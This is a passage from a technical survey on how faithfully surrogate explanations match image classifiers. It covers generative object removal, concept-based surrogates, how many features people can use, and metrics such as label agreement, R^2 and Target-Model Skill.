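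An object also affects the picture outside its outline. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSOR* that shadows and reflections remain after an editor erases the object, and that the masks people draw often miss them. If a car's shadow stays on the road, the classifier may still detect a car, and the surrogate will then give the car too little weight. If the editor also repaints the kerb, the surrogate will attribute the kerb's effect to the car. One precaution is to inspect the edits. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) discard images in which the removal failed, substantially changed other content or left conspicuous traces.

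Whoever edits the image also has to choose what replaces the object, and the object's weight is always relative to that choice. In medical images, there is sometimes a natural replacement. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. A parked car has no standard replacement, since the space could hold empty road, a bicycle or another car.

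Random variation in the edits also means that a surrogate can't be guaranteed to match the black box exactly on selected copies of the image, as it can with masking. Sokol and Flach fit a regression tree to the masked copies, find the least-masked copy that reaches each leaf, and store the black box's output for that copy in the leaf. The guarantee requires each list of present and absent regions to correspond to a single image, but a generative editor may produce a different background each time.

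### UnCLE

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) combines object removal with existing explanation methods in a framework called UnCLE, which can be applied to image classifiers.

1. SAM outlines the objects in the photograph, and each becomes a yes-or-no feature.
2. The explanation method draws random lists of ones and zeros. For a photograph with four objects, the list 1, 0, 1, 1 means that only the second object should disappear.
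3. An image generator called Blended Latent Diffusion repaints the region of each object marked zero, following the instruction "Integrate this area into the background of the image."
4. The black box labels the edited copies.
5. The explanation method fits its usual surrogate to the lists and the black box's outputs.

Only the features and the perturbations change, so the same procedure works with several methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP both return a weight for each object, and Kernel SHAP's weights are estimates of Shapley values from a weighted linear regression. Anchors returns a set of objects that is enough to keep the prediction the same. LORE fits a decision tree around the image and uses it to find counterfactuals, which are changes that would lead to a different label. For example, the classifier might no longer predict "pickup" if the truck were removed and the house stayed.

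The features can also be attributes of an object, such as its colour or texture. Liu and colleagues show an example in which the generator changes an object's attributes but keeps the object. This could separate the effect of a car from the effect of its paint, which removing the car can't do.

To check the edits, Liu and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. They made ten edited copies of each photograph and ran an object detector on the copies. In 98.1% of them, the detector found the objects that should be there and none of those that should be gone. With a second image generator, the figure was 97.5%. This check would not detect a leftover shadow or a repainted kerb. It also used outlines drawn by people, whereas the explanations use outlines from SAM, which may be less tidy.

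### Agreement with the classifier

Liu and colleagues tested three image classifiers (YOLOv8, a vision transformer and ResNet-50) on three image collections (ImageNet, Caltech-101 and the CUB birds). For each edited copy, they used the explanation to predict whether the classifier would keep its original label. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions across the nine combinations of classifier and collection. ConceptLIME is an earlier adaptation of LIME to concepts.

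| Explanation | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptLIME | 72.1% | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| *Explain Any Concept* | 74.3% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| Kernel SHAP with UnCLE | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| UnCLE's combined explanation | 89.1% | 91.0% | 92.6% |

The combined explanation includes weights, sufficient conditions and counterfactuals, so a user who reads only the weights should expect agreement closer to 87% than 91%. The rules probably account for the extra four points, since they can capture combinations of objects.

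The test images favour UnCLE because they are edited copies, the kind its surrogates were trained on, while *Explain Any Concept* used masked copies for training. A separate comparison makes it less likely that this explains all of UnCLE's better results. Liu and colleagues compared each standard method with its UnCLE version on images altered in the standard method's own way, which should favour the standard version. UnCLE still raised the average precision of Anchors' rules by 13.0 percentage points and that of LORE's rules by 10.6, though these averages also include tests on text.

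Neither comparison shows how the classifier behaves on real photographs without the object. The classifier might react to traces left by the image generator, and the surrogate would then learn that reaction as the effect of removing the object. An engineer with a fixed camera could easily test this by photographing a street before and after a car drives away, then comparing the change in the classifier's output with the surrogate's prediction.

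UnCLE also works on models that take both pictures and text. Liu and colleagues used it to explain the answers that Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, gave to 250 yes-or-no questions about photographs. UnCLE raised the precision of Anchors' rules from 75.4% to 93.1% and their coverage from 10.5% to 21.8%. LORE's precision rose less, from 64.7% to 73.2%.

For LIME, they removed the most important features first and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. The average drop was 40.7 percentage points with UnCLE and 24.5 without it. This result is harder to interpret, because an object can cover much more of the image than a superpixel does. As with the insertion score in Kong and colleagues' study, a method can do well on this test partly by choosing large regions.

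### The study with 18 participants

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people can use the explanations to predict a classifier's behaviour. They recruited 18 graduate students who knew machine learning but were not experts in explanation methods. In each test, a participant saw a photograph, YOLOv8's label for it, and either the weights from *Explain Any Concept* or a rule from UnCLE. The participant then predicted how YOLOv8 would behave on five edited copies of the photograph.

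In one task, participants said whether the classifier would keep its label. With the weights from *Explain Any Concept*, they answered "yes" for 57.0% of the copies, and 63.9% of those answers were correct. With UnCLE's version of Anchors, the figures were 60.0% and 72.0%. In the other task, participants said whether the label would change. With the weights, they answered "yes" for 29.3% of the copies, and 82.8% of those answers were correct. With UnCLE's version of LORE, the figures were 36.1% and 97.0%.

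The result for changed labels is more convincing. Each task had 900 answers, or about 450 per type of explanation if participants saw the two types equally often. With that many answers, the 14-point gain from LORE is about four standard errors, while the eight-point gain from Anchors is only about two. Both gains are less certain than these figures suggest, because the calculation treats the answers as independent, and all the participants judged copies of the same ten photographs.

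Two features of the study's design limit what we can conclude from either gain. Before the study, Liu and colleagues gave the students a deliberately counterintuitive explanation and kept only those who followed it. This ensured that participants used the explanations, but ordinary users may trust their own judgement instead. The study also compared rules with weights, so it can't separate the benefit of rules from the benefit of generative editing. A rule such as "if this region changes, the label changes" nearly answers the question participants were asked. A fairer test of the editing would give both groups Anchors' rules, derived from masked images for one group and from edited images for the other.

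### Running cost

Liu and colleagues report that standard LIME took 2.35 seconds per image and LIME with UnCLE took 12.31, using 1,000 altered copies in each case. Anchors went from 3.75 to 7.67 seconds with UnCLE, even though it needed only 71 copies instead of 193. When they gave the methods equal time, UnCLE did worse than the others if that time was very short and better if it was longer.

These times seem surprisingly short, since 1,000 edits in 12 seconds is 12 milliseconds per edit, including running the classifier. Zhou and colleagues designed their object remover for speed, and they say it takes just under a second for a 1024 by 1024 pixel image. Smaller images and batch processing would account for some of the difference, but anyone planning to explain thousands of photographs should time a few first.

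A photograph with few objects requires fewer generated images. Five objects allow only 32 combinations, so 1,000 random lists would repeat most of them many times. The user could instead generate one image for each combination, or a few for each to see how much the classifier's output depends on the background the generator produces.

### Can the object scores be trusted?

An explanation may name an object even when the score behind that name depends on something else in the image. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested for this in photographs of the retina. They used two programs to score lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM, a medical version of SAM, outlined these features, and Qwen2.5-VL answered questions about them.

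The researchers took 40 photographs, ten from each of four public collections, and cut each into about seven patches. They then blacked out patches in 50 combinations and recorded how each feature's score changed. They trained a surrogate to predict these changes from the list of visible patches. The black box was the program that scores the features, rather than a classifier that makes a diagnosis.

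A weighted sum of patches was a poor surrogate, reproducing 53% of the variation in MedSAM's scores and 33% in Qwen2.5-VL's. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, reproduced 85% and 51% with the same number of masked images, but it is harder to interpret than a list of weights.

Mollapour and colleagues also measured whether masking more of a feature's own area caused a larger change in its score. It did for Qwen2.5-VL's vessel scores, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.71 in the four collections, all statistically significant. The model's correlations for lesions and the optic disc were between 0.17 and 0.45, and none was significant. MedSAM's correlations were significant in only three of the twelve combinations of feature and collection. With ten photographs per collection, the test could easily have missed a real relationship, but these results give little reason to trust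 the scores whose correlations were not significant.

Adding a hospital logo to the photographs gave the clearest warning. A logo has no medical meaning, so the explanation should stay the same. Mollapour and colleagues measured the overlap between the explanations before and after, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. For MedSAM, the overlap was 0.25 to 0.43 for vessels. For the optic disc, it was at least 0.91 in three collections but only 0.45 in the fourth. For Qwen2.5-VL, the optic disc instead had the lower overlap, at 0.43 to 0.67, compared with 0.67 to 1.00 for lesions.

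Yet the explanations hardly varied when Mollapour and colleagues repeated the analysis on an unchanged photograph. The standard deviation of the importance scores was below 0.02 in every case. Getting the same explanation twice is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Adding an irrelevant mark to the image is a better test and takes little more effort.

The audit is limited by its reliance on unnatural masked images. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that a strong correlation does not prove that a feature caused the output, and they had no clinicians assess the explanations. They also tried to include Gemini, Google's commercial model, but had to leave it out because repeated queries with altered retinal images seemed to trigger its safety or usage restrictions. Outside auditors may face the same obstacle with other commercial systems, since LIME with UnCLE sends 1,000 altered copies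 of a photograph to explain a single prediction.

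## How much of a vision system's behaviour can named features account for?

A surrogate makes the same prediction for every scene with the same feature values, even when the black box's outputs for those scenes differ. These differences limit how closely the surrogate can match the black box.

### Two sources of disagreement

A short calculation gives the size of the limit. Let $f$ be the black box's output as a number, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Scenes with the same feature vector $z$ have an average output, $\mathbb{E}[f\mid z]$, and some spread around it, $\mathrm{Var}(f\mid z)$. The surrogate's error on any one scene is the sum of two parts:

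$$f-s(z)=\bigl(f-\mathbb{E}[f\mid z]\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z]-s(z)\bigr).$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. For a fixed $z$, the second part is constant and the first averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well. Averaging over all scenes leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-s(z))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid z)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z]-s(z))^2\bigr].$$

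The first term on the right is the remainder, measured as squared error. It does not contain $s$, so no surrogate on these features can reduce it, even with a deeper tree or a larger training set. Reducing it requires more features or more precise ones. The second term is the error due to the surrogate's simple form, plus any error from fitting it to limited data. A flexible surrogate with enough data can bring this term close to zero by predicting the average output for each $z$.

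If the output is a label, the best guess for each $z$ is the label the black box gives most often for that $z$, so the highest possible agreement is $\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_y P(f=y\mid z)\bigr]$.

### Near cars and unrecorded pedestrians

Suppose a detector fails exactly when the car is near or a pedestrian is present. The car is near in half the scenes, and pedestrians appear in 20% of scenes, independently of the car's distance. As in Kim and colleagues' T-junction scenes, nobody recorded the pedestrians, so distance is the only recorded feature.

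The detector always fails in near scenes, so the variance there is 0. It fails in 20% of far scenes, where the variance is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. The remainder is the average of the two, 0.08. The best surrogate on distance reaches this limit by predicting 1 for near scenes and 0.2 for far ones. A surrogate with no features does best by predicting the overall failure rate, 0.6, for every scene, with a squared error of 0.24. Using distance therefore removes two thirds of the error.

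The best surrogate is a rule that predicts failure for near scenes and success for far ones. It agrees with the detector on 90% of scenes. The other 10% are all failures caused by a pedestrian at long range, so the surrogate misses a sixth of the detector's failures.

Now suppose someone records the pedestrians. The two features determine the outcome, so the remainder is zero, and a decision tree with two tests matches the detector exactly. A weighted sum still has a squared error of at least 0.04, because it cannot express that a pedestrian makes no difference when the car is already near. Rounding the sum to yes or no removes this error here, but it would not help if the detector failed when exactly one of the two conditions held. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) uses that case to show that a linear model can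 fall short even when no feature is missing.

An engineer working with photographs cannot render the same $z$ several times to estimate the remainder, and few photographs have the same values for a long list of features. The engineer can instead fit a flexible model, such as a random forest, to the same features and test it on new images. The model's expected error is at least as large as the remainder, so its test error gives an upper estimate of the remainder. If the readable surrogate does much worse than the flexible model, the problem is the surrogate's form, and adding features may be the wrong fix.

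### Matching a scene classifier with 112 attributes

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the clearest measurement on a real network in *ELUDE*. They explained a ResNet-18 (a small network by current standards) that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. They also grouped its outputs into 16 broader scene types and, separately, into indoor and outdoor.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used a linear model to predict the network's output from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a photograph contains sky, a bed or a floor. The labels came with ADE20k, an existing photograph collection. They fitted the model on 11,839 photographs, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and tested it on 3,947 others. They then did the same for two classifiers of bird species, using 112 attributes from the CUB collection.

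| Black box | Possible outputs | Matched by attributes alone | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene network, indoor or outdoor | 2 | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| Scene network, scene types | 16 | 46.2% | 78.0% |
| Concept bottleneck model, birds | 200 | 29.4% | not given |
| Standard ResNet-18, birds | 200 | 26.6% | not given |

The ceiling is an estimate of how well a linear surrogate could do with the network's own information. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the attributes with the activations that feed the network's last layer, then fitted a linear model to the same photographs. The ceiling is below 100% partly because the network was trained on different photographs. More photographs could raise it, so it is not a strict limit like the remainder. For the original 365 outputs, a linear model on these activations can match the network perfectly, because the network's last layer is such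 a model.

Telling indoors from outdoors took only six attributes. Sky, trees and buildings counted towards outdoors, and floors, walls and ceilings towards indoors.

For the 16 scene types, the surrogate used 29 attributes and matched the network on 46.2% of photographs overall. It matched 99.0% of the photographs that the network labelled "home or hotel" and 93.5% of those labelled as commercial buildings or towns, but none of those in seven other types, including mountains and deserts, indoor sports, and industrial sites. The average match rate across the 16 types is only about 21%. The overall rate is higher because ADE20k contains many pictures of homes.

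The surrogate was also uneven when Ramaswamy and colleagues used 660 attributes to explain all 365 outputs. It matched the network more than 80% of the time on eight places, including bedrooms, kitchens, streets and skyscrapers. But it never predicted 46 of the 121 places that the network predicted at least fairly often.

All the surrogates were linear, so some of the gap between 46.2% and 78.0% may come from combinations of attributes that a weighted sum cannot express, rather than from missing features. A random forest on the same 112 attributes would have helped separate the two causes.

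Surrogates can also match a network less closely on harder tasks when their features have no names. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, built surrogates from groups of similar activations inside a network. The surrogate matched 92.3% of the network's outputs on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), but only 61% on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20. The two tests also used different networks, so the number of classes is not the only possible reason for the drop.

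### Inside the remainder

Ramaswamy and colleagues went on to examine what the attributes had missed. They added a second part to the surrogate, which works on the network's activations $\varphi(x)$ and gives each class the score

$$W^\top z+V^\top U\varphi(x).$$

The matrix $U$ compresses the activations into $r$ unnamed numbers, and $V$ contains their weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the attribute weights $W$ first, then $U$ and $V$. If they had fitted all three together, $U$ and $V$ could have reproduced the network's last layer without using the attributes.

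Just four unnamed numbers raised the match rate for the 16 scene types from 46.2% to over 70%, and eight raised it to over 75%, close to the ceiling. The researchers looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest values of each number. The photographs had no obvious theme when there were only one or two numbers, but some themes emerged with four or more, such as castle-like buildings, people eating, shop windows and golf courses. An engineer could add these to the list of attributes and fit the surrogate again. Other numbers only picked out one kind of place within a scene type, such as galleries among indoor cultural places, which does little to explain how the network recognises them.

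For 21 of the 29 attributes, heatmaps of the second part overlapped less with the labelled object than heatmaps of the full network did. The exceptions were mostly backgrounds such as walls and sky. The network may therefore use the surroundings in ways that a list of objects does not record.

On the bird photographs, a surrogate given the true values of 112 named attributes matched only 29.4% of the outputs of a concept bottleneck model trained by Koh and colleagues. This is surprising because the model computes the species from those same attributes. The match was only 2.8 percentage points better than for an ordinary network, a difference that could be chance with about 1,160 test photographs. For each species, only about two of the surrogate's ten most important attributes were also among the bottleneck model's top ten.

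Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck's attribute scores contain more information than the yes-or-no labels the surrogate received, a form of the leakage discussed in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). The results from adding unnamed features support this explanation. Eight unnamed numbers taken from the bottleneck's attribute scores raised the match rate to over 80%, and some of them corresponded to single species, such as the rock wren, that the surrogate had never identified from the attributes alone. The ordinary network needed 32 unnamed numbers to pass 80%. But noise in CUB's labels and having only about 17 photographs per species for fitting probably lowered the match rate for both classifiers.

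*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test that replaces a bottleneck's attribute scores with the true values. Accuracy rose for three kinds of bottleneck but fell sharply for a fourth, which had learned its attributes without human labels. That model must therefore have relied on something other than the attributes' meanings.

An auditor who can only query a system, and so has no activations to compress, can still collect the images on which the surrogate and the black box disagree and look for something those images have in common. In the near-cars example, every such image would show a pedestrian.

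### Unnamed information that a model does not need

Research on concept bottlenecks gives a reason not to assume that eight unnamed numbers represent eight missing features. Designers often add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that bypasses the named features, because the features leave out something the task requires. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) call this problem concept incompleteness in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They also point out that when a user corrects a named feature, the unnamed numbers usually stay the same, so the correction has less effect.

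Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing the channel's contents with values that don't depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy often changed their predictions, even on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the named features were the digits themselves. Some of these models used the side channel even though they were flexible enough to add the digits without it.

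When Debot and Marra penalised reliance on the side channel during training, the flexible models could still add the digits accurately from the named features alone. Models with a linear final step were accurate only when they relied on the side channel, because a linear step cannot turn yes-or-no digit features into the right sum. The side channel was supplying combinations of features that were already named. ELUDE's unnamed numbers may partly do the same, since its attribute model is also linear.

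In other cases, the side channel does fill a gap in the features. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) examined a side channel in a classifier of clothing pictures. The channel's values hardly varied for trousers and bags, which the named features could identify, but varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the features could not tell apart.

### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

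An older method reports a remainder for every prediction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, took the list of weights that a network's last layer uses for a class, $w_k$, and rewrote it as

$$w_k=s_1q_1+\dots+s_nq_n+r.$$

Each $q_i$ is the direction in the network's activations that best detects a named object or part, such as a sofa. At each step, the method adds the object that most reduces the leftover $r$, allowing only positive weights $s_i$. Multiplying both sides by an image's activations divides the class score among the objects and the leftover. For one image of a living room, the wall contributed 24.8% of the score, the sofa 9.3%, the table 6.25% and the leftover 40.2%.

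For a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes, 660 candidate objects and parts left an average of 65.9% of the score unexplained. ELUDE misreports this number as the share explained. The number is not directly comparable with ELUDE's match rates, because a surrogate can match the model's label while accounting for only a third of that label's score. Allowing only positive weights also increases the unexplained share. ELUDE allows negative weights, so it can count the presence of sky as evidence against an indoor scene.

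Zhou and colleagues warn that even a very large vocabulary of named features might leave some of a network's behaviour unexplained, since the network may use visual patterns for which people have no concept.

### Evidence from newer systems

Nobody seems to have repeated ELUDE's measurement on the large pretrained networks now in common use. The closest evidence suggests they would be no easier to describe. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested how well people understood the internal features of six vision transformers, for instance by asking them to predict where in a new image a feature would respond. In its analysis of 377 participants, the features of all four foundation models tested (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) were harder to understand than those of an ordinary classifier of the same size. But the study concerned internal features, and a network can combine obscure features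 into outputs that a few named properties predict well.

A feature can be on the list and still leave some of a current detector's behaviour unexplained. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) analyses detectors that look for drones in thermal images. Its data set has a yes-or-no label related to low contrast between a drone and its background. The detectors failed more often where labels like this one applied, but they also missed drones in front of buildings where nobody had marked low contrast. The paper suggests that a yes-or-no label does not fully capture contrast and that the structure of the background may also matter. A measured contrast value could account for some of the failures that the label misses, without adding a feature to the list.

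The features that people would name first may account for very little. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) studied five detectors that find objects in snowy streets using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, rather than a camera. The amount of snowfall hardly predicted which objects they missed. The best predictors were the object's distance and the number of laser points that hit it, which together received 40–50% of the total importance in one data set. That percentage is a share of the predictions of a model fitted to the listed features, so it leaves out any of the detectors' behaviour that those features don't explain. Distance and the number of laser points each had a correlation with detection of only about 0.3 in magnitude.

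All these figures also depend on the images used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, fitted linear surrogates to the same scene network using two different photograph collections. The main objects in the explanation of "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with one collection, but a plaything and a road with the other. They recommend using images similar to the network's training images. To learn how a system behaves in use, however, it is better to use images from the setting where it operates.

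### How many features can people use?

Adding a feature can never increase the remainder, because knowing more about a scene cannot increase the average spread of the outputs. A longer list could therefore be a response to ELUDE's results, but it has two drawbacks. Agreement can rise even when the additions are meaningless, as it did when Schmalwasser and colleagues added more and more random scores. A longer explanation is also harder to read. In one example from *Overlooked Factors*, the explanation of "bedroom" is a weighted sum of 37 objects, from a bed (+4.2) down to a flower (−0.1).

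Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people cope with such lists by recruiting 125 participants online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Three groups saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 objects and ticked those they could see. The interface calculated scores for four classes from the ticks, and participants guessed which class the network had chosen. A fourth group saw example images of each class instead of a list.

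| Explanation | Objects present that participants recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 objects | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 objects | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 objects | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants took more time with longer lists and overlooked more of the objects, but their guesses about the network did not get worse. Lists of any length were barely more useful than example images, and scores varied so much between participants that this small advantage may be due to chance.

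Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 objects, after seeing how often each one matched the network. The most popular length was 16, with 33% of the votes, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should use no more than 32 concepts.

The evidence for that number is not strong, because it comes from people's preferences and a task in which they ticked boxes by hand. A simulator or an annotator would fill in the features automatically, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list than a member of the public. Even so, ELUDE's result is discouraging. Its surrogate for the 16 scene types used 29 attributes, near the top of the range that people accept, and matched fewer than half of the network's outputs.

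A newer study suggests that a short list is not enough if its entries are wrong. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, showed 50 people the attributes that various bottleneck models had used to classify birds or scenes. Each person saw 30 examples and judged from the attributes alone whether the model's answer was right. Their average confidence in a model correlated strongly with the share of its listed attributes that were truly present ($r=0.94$). It correlated less strongly with how short the lists were, and that correlation was not statistically significant ($r=0.63$). Judging by the reported p-values, these correlations rest on only about eight models, and people can be confident in a model without understanding it.

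The study's bird models show a trade-off between accuracy and short, correct explanations. The model that best balanced short lists, correct attributes and accuracy used about 11 of the 312 available attributes per photograph. Roughly 54% of those were present, and it named the right species 77.5% of the time. The most accurate model was right 83.2% of the time, but it used about 51 attributes per photograph, and only 15% of them were present. The models also differed in how they detected attributes, since Panousis and Marcos trained the first model's detector on human labels, whereas the second relied on CLIP.

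Adding features does not always increase a surrogate's agreement with the vision system. Kumar and Ahuja tested methods that discover concepts inside a network, using progressively more concepts. Four of the methods improved only marginally or got worse on at least one measure. Two improved steadily before levelling off, and the point where improvement levels off is a sensible place to stop adding concepts.

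A surrogate can draw on a long list of features while showing the reader only a few for each image. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a bird classifier kept its full accuracy of 76.46% when it used only the five most important concepts for each photograph. That classifier computes its answers from concepts, so the result does not show that five features would suffice for an ordinary network. The approach is also better suited to explaining a system's answer for one image than its overall behaviour, because the five concepts can change from one photograph to the next.

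## How is fidelity measured, and when does a high score mislead?

Several metrics measure how well a surrogate's outputs match the black box's on new scenes, and a surrogate that has learned almost nothing can score well on some of them.

### Label agreement and the base rate

Label agreement is the share of scenes on which the surrogate and the black box give the same answer. Craven and Shavlik used it for their extracted tree, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used it for their scene attributes. The measure needs only the two models' labels, so it works for any system one can query.

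Label agreement is a poor measure of fidelity when one label is much more common than the others. SqueezeDet got 89.6% of Kim and colleagues' cut-in images right. A surrogate that ignores the scene features and always predicts "correct" would therefore agree with the detector's results 89.6% of the time, but it would miss all the failures, which are what the engineer wanted to understand.

Scoring fidelity separately for successes and failures reveals the problem, because the constant surrogate matches 100% of the successes and 0% of the failures. Dembinsky and colleagues list work that calculates fidelity per class for this reason.

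The F1 score is often recommended for unbalanced data, but it can fall into the same trap. Kim and colleagues scored their rules for success this way, combining a rule's precision with the share of all successes it covers. For the cut-in scenes, their best rule scored 0.778. Always predicting "correct" has a precision of 0.896 and covers every success, which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.896\times1}{0.896+1}\approx0.945.$$

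Always predicting success would have scored higher than every success rule in all four kinds of scene. The rules are still more informative, since they all had higher precision. F1 should be calculated for the rare outcome, failure, because a surrogate that never predicts failure then scores zero.

### Differences in probability

Label agreement ignores most of the information in the probabilities that many classifiers return. If the black box gives "car" a probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.51, their labels agree. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the labels can disagree even though the two outputs are nearly identical.

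Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the average squared difference instead:

$$D(s,f)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-f)^2\bigr].$$

The squared difference between the surrogate's output $s$ and the black box's output $f$ can be interpreted as a forecasting penalty. Suppose an event $Y$, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, has probability $f$. A forecaster who announces $s$ receives a penalty of $(s-Y)^2$, known as the Brier score. The expected penalty is $s^2-2sf+f$ for announcing $s$ and $f-f^2$ for announcing $f$. The difference is $(s-f)^2$, which is the expected extra penalty for relying on the surrogate instead of the black box. The black box doesn't have to be accurate for this interpretation to hold, because the calculation only supposes that $f$ is the true probability.

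A squared difference of 0.05 is hard to judge without knowing how much the outputs vary. $R^2$ adjusts for this:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-s)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

It is a standard score for local surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) defines fidelity as this score, and Mollapour and colleagues report it alongside squared and absolute errors.

The drawback of this adjustment is that $R^2$ can change a lot while the surrogate's errors stay the same. Suppose a surrogate is typically off by 0.05. If the black box's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.30 over the test scenes, $R^2$ is 0.97. If the test scenes are more alike and the standard deviation is only 0.06, $R^2$ falls to 0.31. Including very easy and very varied scenes in the test can therefore raise $R^2$ without any improvement in the surrogate. It is safer to report the error as well.

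### Skill against a reference predictor

Burger's Target-Model Skill compares the surrogate with an explicit alternative, the reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{skill}(s;r)=1-\frac{D(s,f)}{D(r,f)}.$$

A surrogate that agrees perfectly with the black box scores 1, one that does only as well as the reference scores 0, and one that does worse than the reference scores below 0.

For the cut-in scenes, let $f$ be 1 when SqueezeDet fails and 0 when it succeeds. An obvious reference is the base rate, which means predicting a 10.4% chance of failure for every scene. Its squared difference is $0.104\times0.896\approx0.093$. Always predicting "correct" has a squared difference of 0.104, so its skill is

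$$1-\frac{0.104}{0.093}\approx-0.12.$$

The surrogate with 89.6% agreement is thus slightly worse than a guess by someone who knows only how often the detector fails.

The table adds an invented rule to this example. The detector fails on about 99 of the 950 test images. The rule flags 50 images, and the detector fails on 30 of them.

| Surrogate | Label agreement | Failures caught | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
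| Always predicts "correct" | 89.6% | 0 of 99 | −0.12 |
| Predicts a 10.4% chance of failure every time | 89.6% | 0 of 99 | 0 |
| Rule, with yes-or-no predictions | 90.6% | 30 of 99 | 0.00 |
| Rule, with probabilities (60% if flagged, 7.7% if not) | 90.6% | 30 of 99 | 0.15 |

Label agreement is nearly the same for a rule that catches 30 failures and a constant prediction that catches none. Skill separates the two only if the rule predicts probabilities, because predicting "failure" with certainty is heavily penalised on the 20 flagged images that the detector gets right. An engineer who reads rules off a decision tree should therefore keep the failure rate in each leaf as well as its majority label.

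When the reference is the average output over the same test scenes, skill and $R^2$ are identical. Burger's version has the advantage of allowing a tougher reference. If distance alone predicts most failures, a surrogate with ten features should have to beat one that uses only distance.

### Scores near the input being explained

A local surrogate is meant to explain one prediction, but its fidelity score is an average over a neighbourhood. Burger tested whether this average hides errors close to the point being explained. He trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then chose 50 locations where the network was undecided, with a predicted probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each location, he fitted a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum converted to a value between 0 and 1) to 3,000 random points around it, then tested the surrogate on 4,500 others.

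| Distance from the point being explained | Share of test points | Squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The overall skill of 0.742 mostly reflects how the surrogate performs at points far from the one being explained. Near that point, skill was only 0.258. At the point itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

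None of the paper's experiments involves images. Burger's data are synthetic and have just two input features, and the other experiments use synthetic data or tables of census and medical records. The 50 locations also lie on the network's decision boundary, where the network is hardest for a simple surrogate to approximate, so the gap could be much smaller elsewhere.

The dilution gets worse with more features. The random points in this experiment have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. With ten features instead of two, fewer than two in a billion such points would fall within 0.3 of the centre. To measure fidelity near one scene, a tester has to generate nearby scenes on purpose.

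The size of the neighbourhood can affect measured fidelity more than anything else. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested LIME on a neural network that classifies wines. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared difference in probability) was 0.064 in the smallest neighbourhood they tried and 0.811 in the largest. A reference predictor that always answered 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, so including one would have shown that LIME did worse than a constant guess in the largest neighbourhood.

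The test inputs should also be possible. When Burger added random noise to five numerical columns of census records, about 73% of the resulting records were impossible. Most had a negative capital gain or a negative capital loss. Most people have zero for both, so the noise makes each value negative half the time, and at least one of them negative three quarters of the time. With scene features, random noise can likewise put a car at a distance of minus two metres, and varying the features independently can produce snow in a tunnel.

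In another test on the census data, surrogates fitted to LIME's own samples had a squared error of 0.0172 on real neighbouring records, compared with 0.0064 for surrogates fitted to resampled real records. The two sampling methods differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show that realism alone reduced the error.

The same test shows that high fidelity does not prove an explanation is right. Burger shuffled columns of the resampled records, which breaks up their natural combinations, and refitted the surrogates. Their errors stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the most important feature changed in 16–20% of cases, compared with 8% when only a new sample was drawn. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, where matching predictions did not imply matching attributions.

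### The reader has to run the surrogate too

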